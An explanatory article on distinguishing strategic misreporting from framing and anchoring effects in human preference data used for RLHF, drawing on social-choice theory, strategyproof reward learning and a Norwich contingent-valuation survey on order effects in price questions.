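# Telling strategic misreporting apart from framing effects in human preference data for AI

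## Preference data for AI and the ways an answer can depart from a preference

Preference data are the ratings, comparisons and survey answers that AI developers collect from people to train or judge an AI system. The people who supply them, called raters, may be paid contractors, chatbot users or members of the public. Developers usually treat each answer as a report of what the rater prefers, but an answer can differ from the preference. In strategic misreporting, raters misstate their preferences on purpose, to push the system in a direction they favour or to earn more for less work. In a framing effect, the wording of the question, the order of the options or a number on the screen changes the answer without the rater intending to misreport. Both can produce the same entry in a dataset, but they need different remedies, and researchers in economics, survey methodology and machine learning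 have looked for ways to tell them apart.

### From answers to a trained model

The main use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority rule. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the rankings and skip the last two steps.

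Raw answers are either ratings of a single reply, for example from 1 to 5, or comparisons between replies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on comparisons as the common practice, with ratings often kept as side information. A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, then reduced each answer to a choice between the two before training. After that reduction, a rater who overstates the strength of a preference doesn't change the training data unless the answer also reverses the order of the replies. Overstatement does affect the result when a developer averages ratings.

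Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert uses this formula to derive the training rule, which is to choose the reward model's parameters that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

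If 100 raters compare A with B and 75 choose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(75/25), about 1.10. If ten of those 75 answer B instead, the difference falls to ln(65/35), about 0.62. The drop is the same whether the ten wanted to steer the model or chose B because it appeared first on the screen.

Reinforcement learning then raises the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

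J = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π_ref its starting version; D_KL measures how far apart the two models are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Training reinforces whatever raised the scores. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists what the single score reflects: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and any influence from how the comparison was framed. It is uncertain how much preference data still comes from people, since developers also use data generated by AI, and the balance in the latest models is not public.

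### Surveys and public consultations

People's answers also reach AI systems through written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several prompts on contested matters and explained their choices. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where the two differed. It also acknowledged that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback. In a follow-up post, OpenAI explained that participants had scored criteria for a reply from −10 to 10, with the size of the number showing how much they cared. Participants could easily overstate their concern on this scale.

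Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a similar document, the company's own statement of values for its model Claude, as a crucial part of training that directly affects the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public-feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. A participant in such a consultation has some reason to think that an answer could change a rule. A contractor paid to compare replies has much less reason to think so, but may care a great deal about the pay.

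### What can come between a preference and an answer

Strategic misreporting means knowingly giving an answer other than one's preference because one expects it to bring a better result. The motive can be the outcome or the pay. With the outcome motive, the rater wants to steer what someone decides or trains, and so must believe that the answer counts for something. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, base their economic theory of surveys on that belief. They call a question consequential if respondents think there is some chance that their answers will influence a decision they care about. With the pay motive, the rater wants more money for less effort, or wants to stay in the pool of people who get work, and need not care what the model learns. Neither motive guarantees success, though *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human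 Feedback* (2025) includes a proof that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, degrade the result of an existing method without limit.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presentation that leaves the substance of the choice unchanged. In the textbook example, Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Anchoring is a framing effect in which a number or label seen beforehand pulls the answer towards it. A rater affected by framing is not concealing anything, and may have no finished preference to conceal. Slovic's *The construction of preference* summarised two decades of research as showing that people often construct their preferences while being asked. It is therefore a little loose to say that framing makes an answer "depart" from a preference; more precisely, the answer would have been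 different under an equally good way of asking.

Three other causes can look like strategic misreporting or a framing effect. The first is carelessness, in which the rater misreads the reply or clicks in the wrong place. Carelessness is hard to separate from the pay motive, because a dataset will rarely show whether a rater deliberately clicked at random to finish sooner or had a lapse of attention.

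A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, traces the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that many people gave answers so weakly related that they looked random when asked the same political question months apart. Such people may be paying attention, but they answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

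Raters may also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may answer sincerely and consistently over time, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference. The researcher has to ask raters how they understand the word, or compare how groups of raters respond across many items.

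Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences, and they recommend a different treatment for each. The list does not include strategic misreporting, though they do not claim it is complete. Their main tool is to check whether a rater answers consistently across repeated or reworded questions, so a rater who exaggerates in the same way every time would pass and be counted as having a genuine preference.

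Whether an answer is misreported also depends on whose preference the question is about. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers' judgment, raters who supply evidence about some fact or about community opinion, and raters who have a say in their own right. If the instructions ask which reply best fits company policy, a rater who sets a personal view aside is following the instructions, not misreporting.

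### One harm rating of 90

Imagine a rater who must score a reply for harm from 0 to 100. The screen shows the average of the earlier scores, 60. The rater enters 90.

The rater may think the reply deserves 90. But suppose four people have already rated it, with scores totaling 240, and the developer will take the mean of all five scores. Suppose also that this rater privately puts the harm at 66. An honest 66 would bring the mean to (240 + 66) / 5 = 61.2, while a 90 would bring it to (240 + 90) / 5 = 66, the result the rater wants. A rater who gives 90 for this reason is acting on the outcome motive, using the number shown on the screen to calculate which score to give.

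The pay motive could yield the same entry by another route. The rater agrees with the 60, but knows that the platform slips in test items with known answers, and believes that it drops people who miss a harmful reply while forgiving false alarms. A high score is then the safe one. (A bonus for agreeing with other raters would have the reverse effect and pull the score to 60.)

Anchoring pulls the score towards 60 as well. If it affected this rater, the score without the line on the screen would have been higher than 90, perhaps 100. Correcting for the outcome motive would lower the score to 66, while correcting for anchoring would raise it to perhaps 100, so a developer who guesses wrong makes the error worse. Other framing effects could push the score up. A harmless reply shown just before may make this one look worse, or the question may ask how dangerous the reply is rather than how safe.

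The remaining causes are simpler. A careless rater might type 90 when they meant 9. A rater with no opinion might pick 90 because it looks suitably serious. Another rater might sincerely answer 90 but take "harmful" to mean offensive, while the others take it to mean likely to cause injury.

The average of 60 may itself be informative. If the task is to judge what most people would find harmful, other people's scores are evidence, and it is sensible for a rater to move towards them. Carson and Groves raise a similar point about payment cards, which list amounts from which survey respondents pick what they would pay for something. The range of amounts on the card can change what respondents expect the thing to cost. This shift is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the respondents now believe they face a different choice.

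The remedy depends on why the answer departs from the preference. If the rater is misreporting strategically, the developer has to change the rule that makes it worthwhile. If the developer used the median of the five scores instead of the mean, a rater whose honest 66 was already above the median could not move it by entering 90. If the motive is pay, what the platform rewards or punishes needs to change. To counter a framing effect, the developer should change the question by hiding the average until the rater has answered, varying the order of the replies, or testing a more neutral wording. A median would help little, since all five raters may have seen the same misleading cue. The developer should leave out a non-attitude or give it less weight, because no payment rule or rewording will bring out an opinion that the rater does not have. Leaving out a strategic rater's answer, however,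 would discard a real opinion along with the exaggeration. The developer should use attention checks if raters are careless, and define the word in question if they disagree about its meaning.

### Procedural invariance

Researchers can look for framing effects by asking the same question in two ways. Theories of rational choice require procedural invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference. People often violate it. In a preference reversal, for instance, someone chooses A over B when the two are side by side but gives B the higher score on a numerical scale. Slovic takes such reversals as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer.

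Carson and Groves object that a rational respondent with fixed preferences would often violate procedural invariance too, because two ways of asking seldom create the same incentives or convey the same information. For example, a respondent who likes option C best, then A, then B can give conflicting answers without any change in preference. Asked to choose between A and C, the respondent says C. Offered all three, the same respondent may say A to keep B from winning, believing that C has no chance and the real contest is between A and B.

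The harm scale can produce a full reversal in the same way. Suppose the rater whose private score for one reply is 66 also judges a second reply and considers it slightly worse, at 70. The four earlier scores for the second reply average 80, so the rater must enter 30 to bring the mean down to 70. The rater has now entered 90 for the first reply and 30 for the second. But if raters were asked only which reply is more harmful, and the majority decided, this rater would have no reason to misreport and would name the second. An analyst who saw only the scores and the choice could easily mistake this for a clear case of constructed preference.

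A failure of procedural invariance shows that the way of asking affected the answers, but not why. Carson and Groves argue that incentives alone can make invariance fail, and that economic theory often predicts in which direction, though they do not deny that psychological effects exist. The direction of the change can help identify the cause. If the developer hides the average of 60, the anchored rater's score should rise from 90, while the strategic rater, who no longer knows what to compensate for, has less reason to go so far above 66. In a group with both kinds of rater, these changes can cancel out and leave the mean score almost the same.

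## When a rater gains by misreporting, and what theory predicts

A rater with an outcome motive cares about the result and believes their answer can affect it. To gain by misreporting, the rater must also have some idea of how the developer combines the answers, because a false answer that helps under one rule can be useless or harmful under another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned decision rules, treats raters as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined.

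Economists call a respondent strategic if they give whichever answer serves them best, and under some rules that answer is the truth. Carson and Groves make this point with Mark Machina in a working paper that appeared in *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop. A procedure is incentive-compatible if the truth is a respondent's best answer, and strategyproof if that holds whatever the others report. The three economists add that the size of the stake generally doesn't change which answer is best, though it may affect whether someone takes part.

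### Exaggeration under a mean and under a median

Suppose five raters score a reply for harm from 0 to 100, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own view. Their views are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. If all five are honest, the mean and the median are both 50.

If the last rater reports 100 instead of 80, the mean rises from 50 to 54, which this rater prefers, but the median stays at 50. The rater could change the median only by reporting less than 50, which would move it further from 80. A report of 10, for example, would lower it to 40. By the same reasoning, no rater can gain by misreporting under the median, whatever the others report.

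The median is therefore strategyproof here, but only because the raters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one favourite score and likes other scores less the further they lie from it on either side. Someone who would accept a very low or a very high score but nothing in between would not have single-peaked preferences. The economist Hervé Moulin studied this condition in a 1980 paper on strategyproof rules.

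Under the median, reporting truthfully is a best reply, but not the only one. The last rater could report anything from 50 to 100 without changing the result. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating, but also nothing by being exact, so a rater who exaggerates from habit or from misunderstanding the rule is no worse off for it.

If all five raters report strategically when their reports are averaged, the two with the lowest views report 0, the two with the highest report 100, and the one in the middle stays at 50. No rater can then bring the mean closer to their own view by changing only their own report. The mean is still 50 because these five views happen to be symmetric, so a developer who looked only at the mean would not notice the misreporting. Anyone who used the reports to study disagreement would mistake a moderately divided group for a polarised one.

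### Which way the answer moves

Showing a rater the other scores gives researchers a way to separate strategy from anchoring. Suppose the rater who wants 80 answers last and sees the average of the other four, s. To bring the mean of all five to 80, the rater must report

x = 5 × 80 − 4s

If the others average 70, this comes to 120. The scale stops at 100, so the rater reports 100 and the mean is 76. If the others average 90, the best report is 40. Within the limits of the scale, each extra point in the number shown lowers the best report by four points. Under anchoring, a higher number shown raises the report. The table compares the two, assuming an anchored rater moves 30% of the way from 80 to the number shown.

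| Others' average, as shown | Strategic report, mean rule | Strategic report, median rule | Anchored report, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 40 | 80 | 83 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 86 |

A researcher could therefore randomly show raters either a higher or a lower number, then tell half of each group that the mean will determine the outcome and the other half that the median will. If the higher number lowers reports under the mean but not under the median, the outcome motive is the likely cause. If it raises reports under both rules, anchoring is a better explanation.

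The strategic rater's best report is 100 whenever the others average below 75, so an experiment that compared averages of 40 and 60 would find no change in the reports of someone who was exaggerating as much as the scale allows. The best report also depends on the number of raters. With 100 raters, one who wants a final mean of 80 should report 100 if the other 99 average 79, and 0 if they average 81. But this rater can move the final mean by at most one point, and may not think it worth the trouble.

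The two responses can also cancel out in a group average, as they can when the developer hides the number. In the table, one strategic rater would almost exactly offset thirteen anchored ones when the number shown rises from 80 to 90. So the researcher needs to look at the spread of the reports, or at how individual raters change, as well as the mean.

Raters may move towards the number because they learn from it, not because they anchor on it. But a rater who learns may still report strategically. Someone who sees a 90 and revises their own view from 80 to 84 should report 5 × 84 − 4 × 90 = 60 under the mean rule, still well below 80. Learning would hide the strategic response completely only if the rater moved at least four fifths of the way to the others' view. Conformity also pulls reports towards the number, whether the rater dislikes standing out or expects a bonus for agreeing. Telling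 raters that a random draw produced the number should reduce both learning and conformity, but anchoring could remain.

Psychological contrast is harder to distinguish from strategy, because both move reports away from the number. A rater who has just seen a 90 may find the reply mild by comparison and give it 70. But contrast should not depend on how the developer combines the scores. A rater who moves away from the number under both rules is probably showing contrast, or has not understood or believed what the researcher said about the median. Comparing reports under the two rules therefore gives better evidence than the direction of movement alone, provided the researcher checks that raters understood the rules.

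### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The median depends on the options lying in a line. Often they don't. For example, a developer choosing among several ways to answer a medical question has no scale on which every rater would place them in the same order. Suppose a rule picks one winner from three or more options, any of which could win, and voters may rank the options in any order. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. Under every other such rule, some voter in some situation does better by misreporting.

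The theorem does not imply that such situations are common or that voters would recognise them. It also doesn't apply to choices between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. Using chance doesn't help much, since Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule involving a lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.

The exception doesn't cover RLHF, even though raters usually compare two replies at a time, because the reward model combines many comparisons into one set of scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies as the Borda count does, by how often each one wins against a randomly drawn alternative. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

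The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Imagine five raters who each compare four replies in every possible pairing, and whose honest rankings are these:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 | D | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | B | A | C | D |

Reply A wins 12 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 11, so A gets the highest score. Rater 5 prefers B. If this rater falsely says that C and D are both better than A, A drops to 10 wins and B gets the highest score with 11. Both lies concern replies that had no chance of winning. Rater 5 told the truth about A and B, so an analyst who checked only that comparison would find nothing wrong.

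To do this, rater 5 has to know that A and B are close and that C and D are far behind. A contractor who sees a few pairs from a large pool usually won't know that, but participants in a public consultation on a well-known controversy might.

Producing a whole ranking instead of a single winner does not help either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that no strategyproof rule for combining rankings can both treat all voters equally and respect unanimous agreement about a pair of options. The proof covers five or more options with an even number of voters, and four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four. It relies on a computer search to rule out the smallest cases.

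### Strategic raters in reinforcement learning

Thomas Kleine Buening and three colleagues turned these ideas into a model of RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters values a reply as a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or detail, using their own weights. The developer knows the features but not the weights, and gives each rater n pairs of replies to compare. Raters choose between replies with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which an honest rater bases on their true weights and a strategic rater bases on different ones. Each rater wants the trained model to score well on their true weights, while the developer wants to maximise welfare, which is the average of those scores across raters.

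One of the paper's examples has two raters and two features, such as warmth and detail. Reply a has 0.5 units of each, and reply b has 0.75 units of warmth and no detail. Rater 1 cares only about warmth and rater 2 only about detail, so a is worth 0.5 to each of them, while b is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both report honestly, a averages 0.5 and b averages 0.375, so the developer trains the model to give a.

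Rater 1 can do better by pretending to dislike detail as much as they like warmth. Reply a then appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, and its apparent average falls to 0.25, so reply b wins. Rater 1 gains a quarter of a unit and rater 2 loses half a unit. The example shows that a rater can gain by misreporting under a method that maximises average welfare, and a similar example shows the same for a method that tries to protect the worst-off rater.

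The paper uses a more extreme case to show that a single rater can do almost unlimited damage. All the other raters want reply a, but the strategic rater gets a tiny benefit from reply b, which also has a large amount of some feature that nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the strategic rater makes b win, and the others lose nearly everything. A rater can convey intensity even in two-way comparisons because, under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Someone who chooses the reply with the feature every time appears to care about it far more than someone who chooses it 60% of the time.

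A rater who slightly prefers one kind of reply and always chooses it has arguably answered each question correctly. In the model, however, an honest rater with a slight preference would sometimes choose the other kind, so it is unclear what counts as misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that if raters could change individual answers after the random draw, it would be hard to separate manipulation from correcting one's own noise. In a real dataset, a careful rater and one who exaggerates could look the same.

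RLHF can be made strategyproof, but doing so can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all five have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice produces a total value of 4.95, but a dictatorship, which picks one rater's favourite, produces only about 1, even if the dictator is chosen at random. More data would not help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what raters want.

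To get around this limit, the paper adds assumptions and proposes an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The algorithm first estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error. For each feature, it then finds all the median weights across raters that those margins allow. It scores each possible policy by its worst result under any of these medians and chooses the policy with the highest score.

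The most a rater can expect to gain by misreporting is then roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover some possible behaviour of the model poorly. If coverage stays the same, quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound. The policy also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided the number of comparisons per rater grows fast enough relative to the number of raters.

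The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions: that a rater's values are a weighted sum of features known to the developer, and that the model can change each feature without affecting the others. The developer then needs only the sign of each feature's median weight to decide whether to maximize or minimize that feature. A rater who agrees with that sign has nothing to gain by misreporting, and one who disagrees can't change it by exaggerating. But if more detail always makes a reply longer, for example, the features are linked and the proof no longer applies. The developer must also know which rater gave which answer, whereas standard training pools all the answers.

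Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They study a model that must choose between pairs of options once deployed. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating if they vote on each pair separately and an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it, because a vote can't express how strongly a rater prefers an option. They show that standard pooled training meets these conditions when raters always choose the option they prefer and the training questions have the same distribution as those in deployment. The model then chooses each option, on average, about as often as the raters did. When answers are noisy, the guarantee fails and raters can manipulate training again.

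The two conclusions differ because the models assume different uses of the scores. In the Borda example, rater 5 could safely lie about A and C because only the top reply mattered. If the deployed model will sometimes choose between A and C, the same lie makes it more likely to choose the one rater 5 likes less. Real training falls between these two cases. It pushes the language model towards high-scoring replies, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model brings training closer to the case where only the top reply matters.

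Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined how much welfare is lost to strategyproofness, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. They compared the best achievable welfare with that of a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences. In theory, the loss can be almost total when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. In the four datasets, the loss was limited, and it was smaller where majorities were larger. The 1/k bound is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would typically lose.

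These results are either theorems about incentives or calculations from preferences that the researchers assumed were sincere. They show when a rater could gain by misreporting, but not whether raters notice or use the opportunity.

### Survey questions that invite misreporting

Carson and Groves apply the same reasoning to surveys, mostly ones that ask what people would pay for public goods such as cleaner water. They start from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that only a question with two possible answers can be incentive-compatible unless one restricts what people may prefer. Many two-answer questions are still not incentive-compatible.

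A yes-or-no question about a public project is incentive-compatible if the government can make everyone pay, if more yes answers make the project more likely, and if nothing else depends on the answer. The vote doesn't need to be binding, and a survey of a sample works as well as a referendum. The question can stop being incentive-compatible if another proposal may follow. In the EPA paper's example of school funding votes, someone who likes the offer may still reject it in the hope of a better one.

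Other formats give respondents a reason to shade their answers, and theory often predicts in which direction:

| Question | Predicted answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would you donate to a new public project? | Too many say yes | A yes helps to start the appeal, and the respondent can leave the giving to others |
| Would you buy this new product? | Too many say yes | A yes makes the product more likely to appear, with no duty to buy it |
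| Would you pay this second, different price? | Usually too many say no | The change suggests that the price is negotiable or uncertain |
| Which of these options do you want, if only one can win? | The better of the two likely winners | A vote for any other option is wasted |
| What is the most you would pay? | Depends on beliefs about cost and about how the agency will use the answer | A high figure may help the project but raise the respondent's share of the cost |

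The direction can change with the respondent's beliefs. People who are sure that a new product will appear, but think the survey could affect its price, should pretend to be more sensitive to price than they are.

A series of paired comparisons, the format closest to RLHF, is harder to analyse. The EPA paper describes a hypothetical survey that asks about several pairs of air pollution levels for a city. Everyone in the city will end up with the same level, so the government must combine the answers. A respondent may then do best by rejecting their favourite level in one of the pairs. Raters who compare many replies to train one model are in a similar position if they care about the result.

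Carson and Groves point to evidence that fits their predictions. In a Rhode Island survey about water supply, 48% supported a plan costing $250, and 46% later voted for it in a binding referendum. But surveys about voluntary donations predict much more giving than takes place. This difference is hard to explain if respondents always tell the truth, or if surveys always inflate answers by a similar amount. The close match in Rhode Island doesn't show that the wording had no effect, though, since the survey and the ballot may have framed the issue the same way.

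Carson and Groves hold that economic theory predicts nothing about how people answer inconsequential questions. Respondents think these questions can't affect anything they care about, so every answer leaves them equally well off. People with nothing to gain may tell the truth, but Carson and Groves reject the common argument that they will, since no economic principle implies it. A rater who believes that nobody will use the answers might be honest, click at random, or follow whatever the wording suggests.

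This position protects the theory from much of the evidence against it, because its defenders can attribute any strange result to respondents who thought their answers didn't matter. The theory also allows many different beliefs about how an agency will use the answers, so it can fit many patterns after the fact. To test it fairly, a researcher has to measure or control those beliefs. Experiments that vary the consequences of an answer try to do this.

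Beliefs also complicate the rule that strategic answers move away from a number and anchored ones towards it. That rule applies when the number is other people's average and the developer takes the mean. In a survey about payment, respondents may instead take a suggested amount as the project's expected cost. Suppose someone values a cleaner lake at $60 and believes that the agency only wants to know how many people would cover the cost, but might charge more to those who name a high figure. On EPA's account of such beliefs, this person's best answer is the expected cost if that is below $60, and zero if it is above. They should therefore answer $20 if the suggested amount is $20 and $50 if it is $50, following the number just as an anchored respondent would. If the suggested amount is $80, the strategic respondent should answer zero, while an anchored respondent should name something above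 $60.

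## Surveys that randomise the order of prices

Economists survey people about what they would pay for public goods such as a cleaner river. Like raters, the respondents make simple choices, and the researcher decides which options each person sees and in what order. If the researcher randomises the order, groups that see different orders should have the same preferences on average, so a difference between their answers means that procedural invariance has failed. Four economists used this method in Norwich, England, to find out whether strategy or anchoring causes such failures. They found large order effects, but their case that strategy caused them is weak.

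### One price, two prices or a range

Economists call this kind of survey contingent valuation. The researcher describes a project and how households would pay for it, then asks whether the respondent would pay a certain price. In the single-bound format, each person hears only one price, and the price varies between people. In 1993 an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration endorsed this format, mainly because a single yes-or-no question can be incentive-compatible. However, each answer provides little information. Someone who accepts £100 might value the project at £101 or £1,000, so the researcher needs a large sample.

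The double-bound format, which dates from 1991, adds a second question. The interviewer names a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. A respondent who refuses £100 but accepts £50 has placed their value between the two. But the second price is a surprise, and it makes the first less believable as the project's cost. Several research teams found that people's first and second answers were inconsistent.

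In 2002 Joseph Cooper, Michael Hanemann and Giovanni Signorello proposed the one-and-one-half-bound format to remove the surprise. The interviewer begins by saying that the project will cost each household between, say, £50 and £100. In the ascending version, the interviewer asks about £50 first, and asks about £100 only if the person says yes. In the descending version, the interviewer asks about £100 first, and asks about £50 only if the person says no. The name includes "half" because only some people are asked a second question.

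Studies for government agencies on several continents soon adopted or recommended the format. The format still mentions two prices, so a respondent can refuse £100 in the hope of paying £50. Cooper and his co-authors reported "no obvious vices" but acknowledged that their sample was too small for a rigorous test. They also found that people who had heard only a single price answered differently from people answering their first question in the new format, which suggests that knowing the range can affect even the first answer.

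### The Norwich survey

In a 2006 conference paper, *Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, Bateman, Day and colleagues reported the first systematic test of the format. Their survey concerned a project to remove phosphates, which over-fertilise rivers and lakes, from household sewage. New equipment at the sewage works would raise every household's annual water bill, and nobody could avoid the charge. Interviewers visited randomly selected households in and around Norwich over five weeks in the summer of 2003, and 1,254 households completed the survey, a response rate of 54%.

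The survey randomly assigned each household to one of thirteen price pairs, using a procedure that respondents did not see. Six combinations appeared in both ascending and descending order: £10 and £50, £25 and £100, £50 and £100, £75 and £100, £100 and £150, and £100 and £200. The thirteenth pair, £48.50 and £98.50, appeared only in ascending order, to check whether more precise-looking prices changed the answers, but they made no clear difference. Each group contained between 90 and 106 households.

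Because the pairs overlap, researchers can hold one price fixed and vary the other price and the order of the two. Ten of the groups heard £100 as one of their two prices. It was the lower price for some groups and the higher price for others, and the interviewer might ask about it first or second.

The researchers counted anyone who refused the lower price as refusing the higher one, and anyone who accepted the higher price as accepting the lower. In the group that heard £50 and then £100, for example, 55.7% accepted £50 and 23.7% accepted both. The group's acceptance rate for £100 is therefore 23.7%, although about 43% of those who heard the second question said yes. Counting this way lets researchers compare whole groups whichever question came first.

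### What each explanation predicts

Two of the explanations that Bateman and colleagues tested come from DeShazo's *Designing Transactions without Framing Effects in Iterative Question Formats* (2002), which developed them for double-bound surveys. In his framing model, people who accept the first price feel they have struck a bargain and count on getting the project at that price. A higher second price then feels like a loss, so they are more likely to refuse it. People who refuse the first price form no such expectation, so their answers to a lower second price are unbiased.

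In DeShazo's anchoring model, people who are unsure what the project is worth to them treat the first price as a clue to its value and move their own figure towards that price. Their first answer doesn't change, because moving towards the price can't carry them past it. But the move makes them more likely to refuse a higher second price and more likely to accept a lower one. DeShazo's double-bound data favoured framing over anchoring.

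In Norwich, people knew both prices before they answered, so Bateman and colleagues added two versions of anchoring in which the anchor lies between the prices. With symmetric anchoring, both prices have equal weight, so their order makes no difference. With asymmetric anchoring, the price the interviewer asks about first has more weight. The table shows how each explanation would change the share of people who accept a given price.

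| Explanation | Lower price, asked second | Lower price, asked first | Higher price, asked first | Higher price, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural invariance | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Framing | No change | No change | No change | Falls |
| Pure anchoring on the first price | Rises | No change | No change | Falls |
| Symmetric anchoring | Rises | Rises equally | Falls | Falls equally |
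| Asymmetric anchoring | Rises most | Rises | Falls | Falls most |

The table has no separate row for strategic misreporting. A respondent who has accepted £50 may refuse £100 because the project can evidently be done for £50, so there is no reason to offer more. That would produce the same pattern as DeShazo's framing model, and Bateman and colleagues concede that the data can't distinguish the two. They instead treat asymmetric anchoring as the sign of strategic answering, because a respondent might reason that the first price is more likely to be the true cost and answer accordingly.

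### Answers to the £100 question

The share of people who accepted £100 varied from 22.1% to 61.5%:

| Position of £100 | Other price in the pair | Accepted £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price, asked second | £200 | 61.5% |
| Lower price, asked second | £150 | 48.4% |
| Lower price, asked first | £200 | 46.9% |
| Lower price, asked first | £150 | 42.1% |
| Higher price, asked first | £75 | 31.1% |
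| Higher price, asked first | £50 | 36.6% |
| Higher price, asked first | £25 | 30.5% |
| Higher price, asked second | £75 | 32.7% |
| Higher price, asked second | £50 | 23.7% |
| Higher price, asked second | £25 | 22.1% |

Procedural invariance clearly fails. The design allows 48 comparisons between groups that saw the same price in different positions. In 44, the difference was in the direction that asymmetric anchoring predicts, and 23 of the 48 differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. The comparisons are not independent, because many reuse the same groups. All seven comparisons between a lower price asked second and a higher price asked second were significant, but every anchoring model predicts that difference, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

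A more useful comparison is between people who heard £100 in their first question. Symmetric and asymmetric anchoring both imply that they should accept £100 more often when it is the lower price of the pair. They did, at rates of 42.1% and 46.9%, compared with 30.5%, 31.1% and 36.6% when it was the higher price. Pure anchoring and framing predict no difference. However, the result was reversed for £50, which 55.7% accepted when it was the lower price and 59.4% when it was the higher price.

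Bateman and colleagues compared the same pairs of prices in opposite orders to separate symmetric from asymmetric anchoring. In their table of acceptance rates, ten of the twelve comparisons went in the direction of asymmetric anchoring, although they write that all twelve did. One of the other two was a tie, with 90.1% accepting £10 in either order. The other was a small reversal, with 31.1% accepting £100 when it was asked before £75 and 32.7% when it was asked after. Seven of the twelve differences were significant, two of them only at the 90% level, so there is still good evidence that order mattered.

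Anchoring also implies that the first price should have a stronger pull the further it is from the second. When £100 came second and was the lower price, acceptance was 48.4% after £150 and 61.5% after £200. When it was the higher price, acceptance was 32.7% after £75 and 22.1% after £25. (The paper's prose swaps these last two figures, but its table gives them in the order that anchoring predicts.) Bateman and colleagues report that three of the four differences they tested were significant. However, no group had more than 106 households, and at that size the percentages in the table imply that at most two of the differences were significant at the 95% level.

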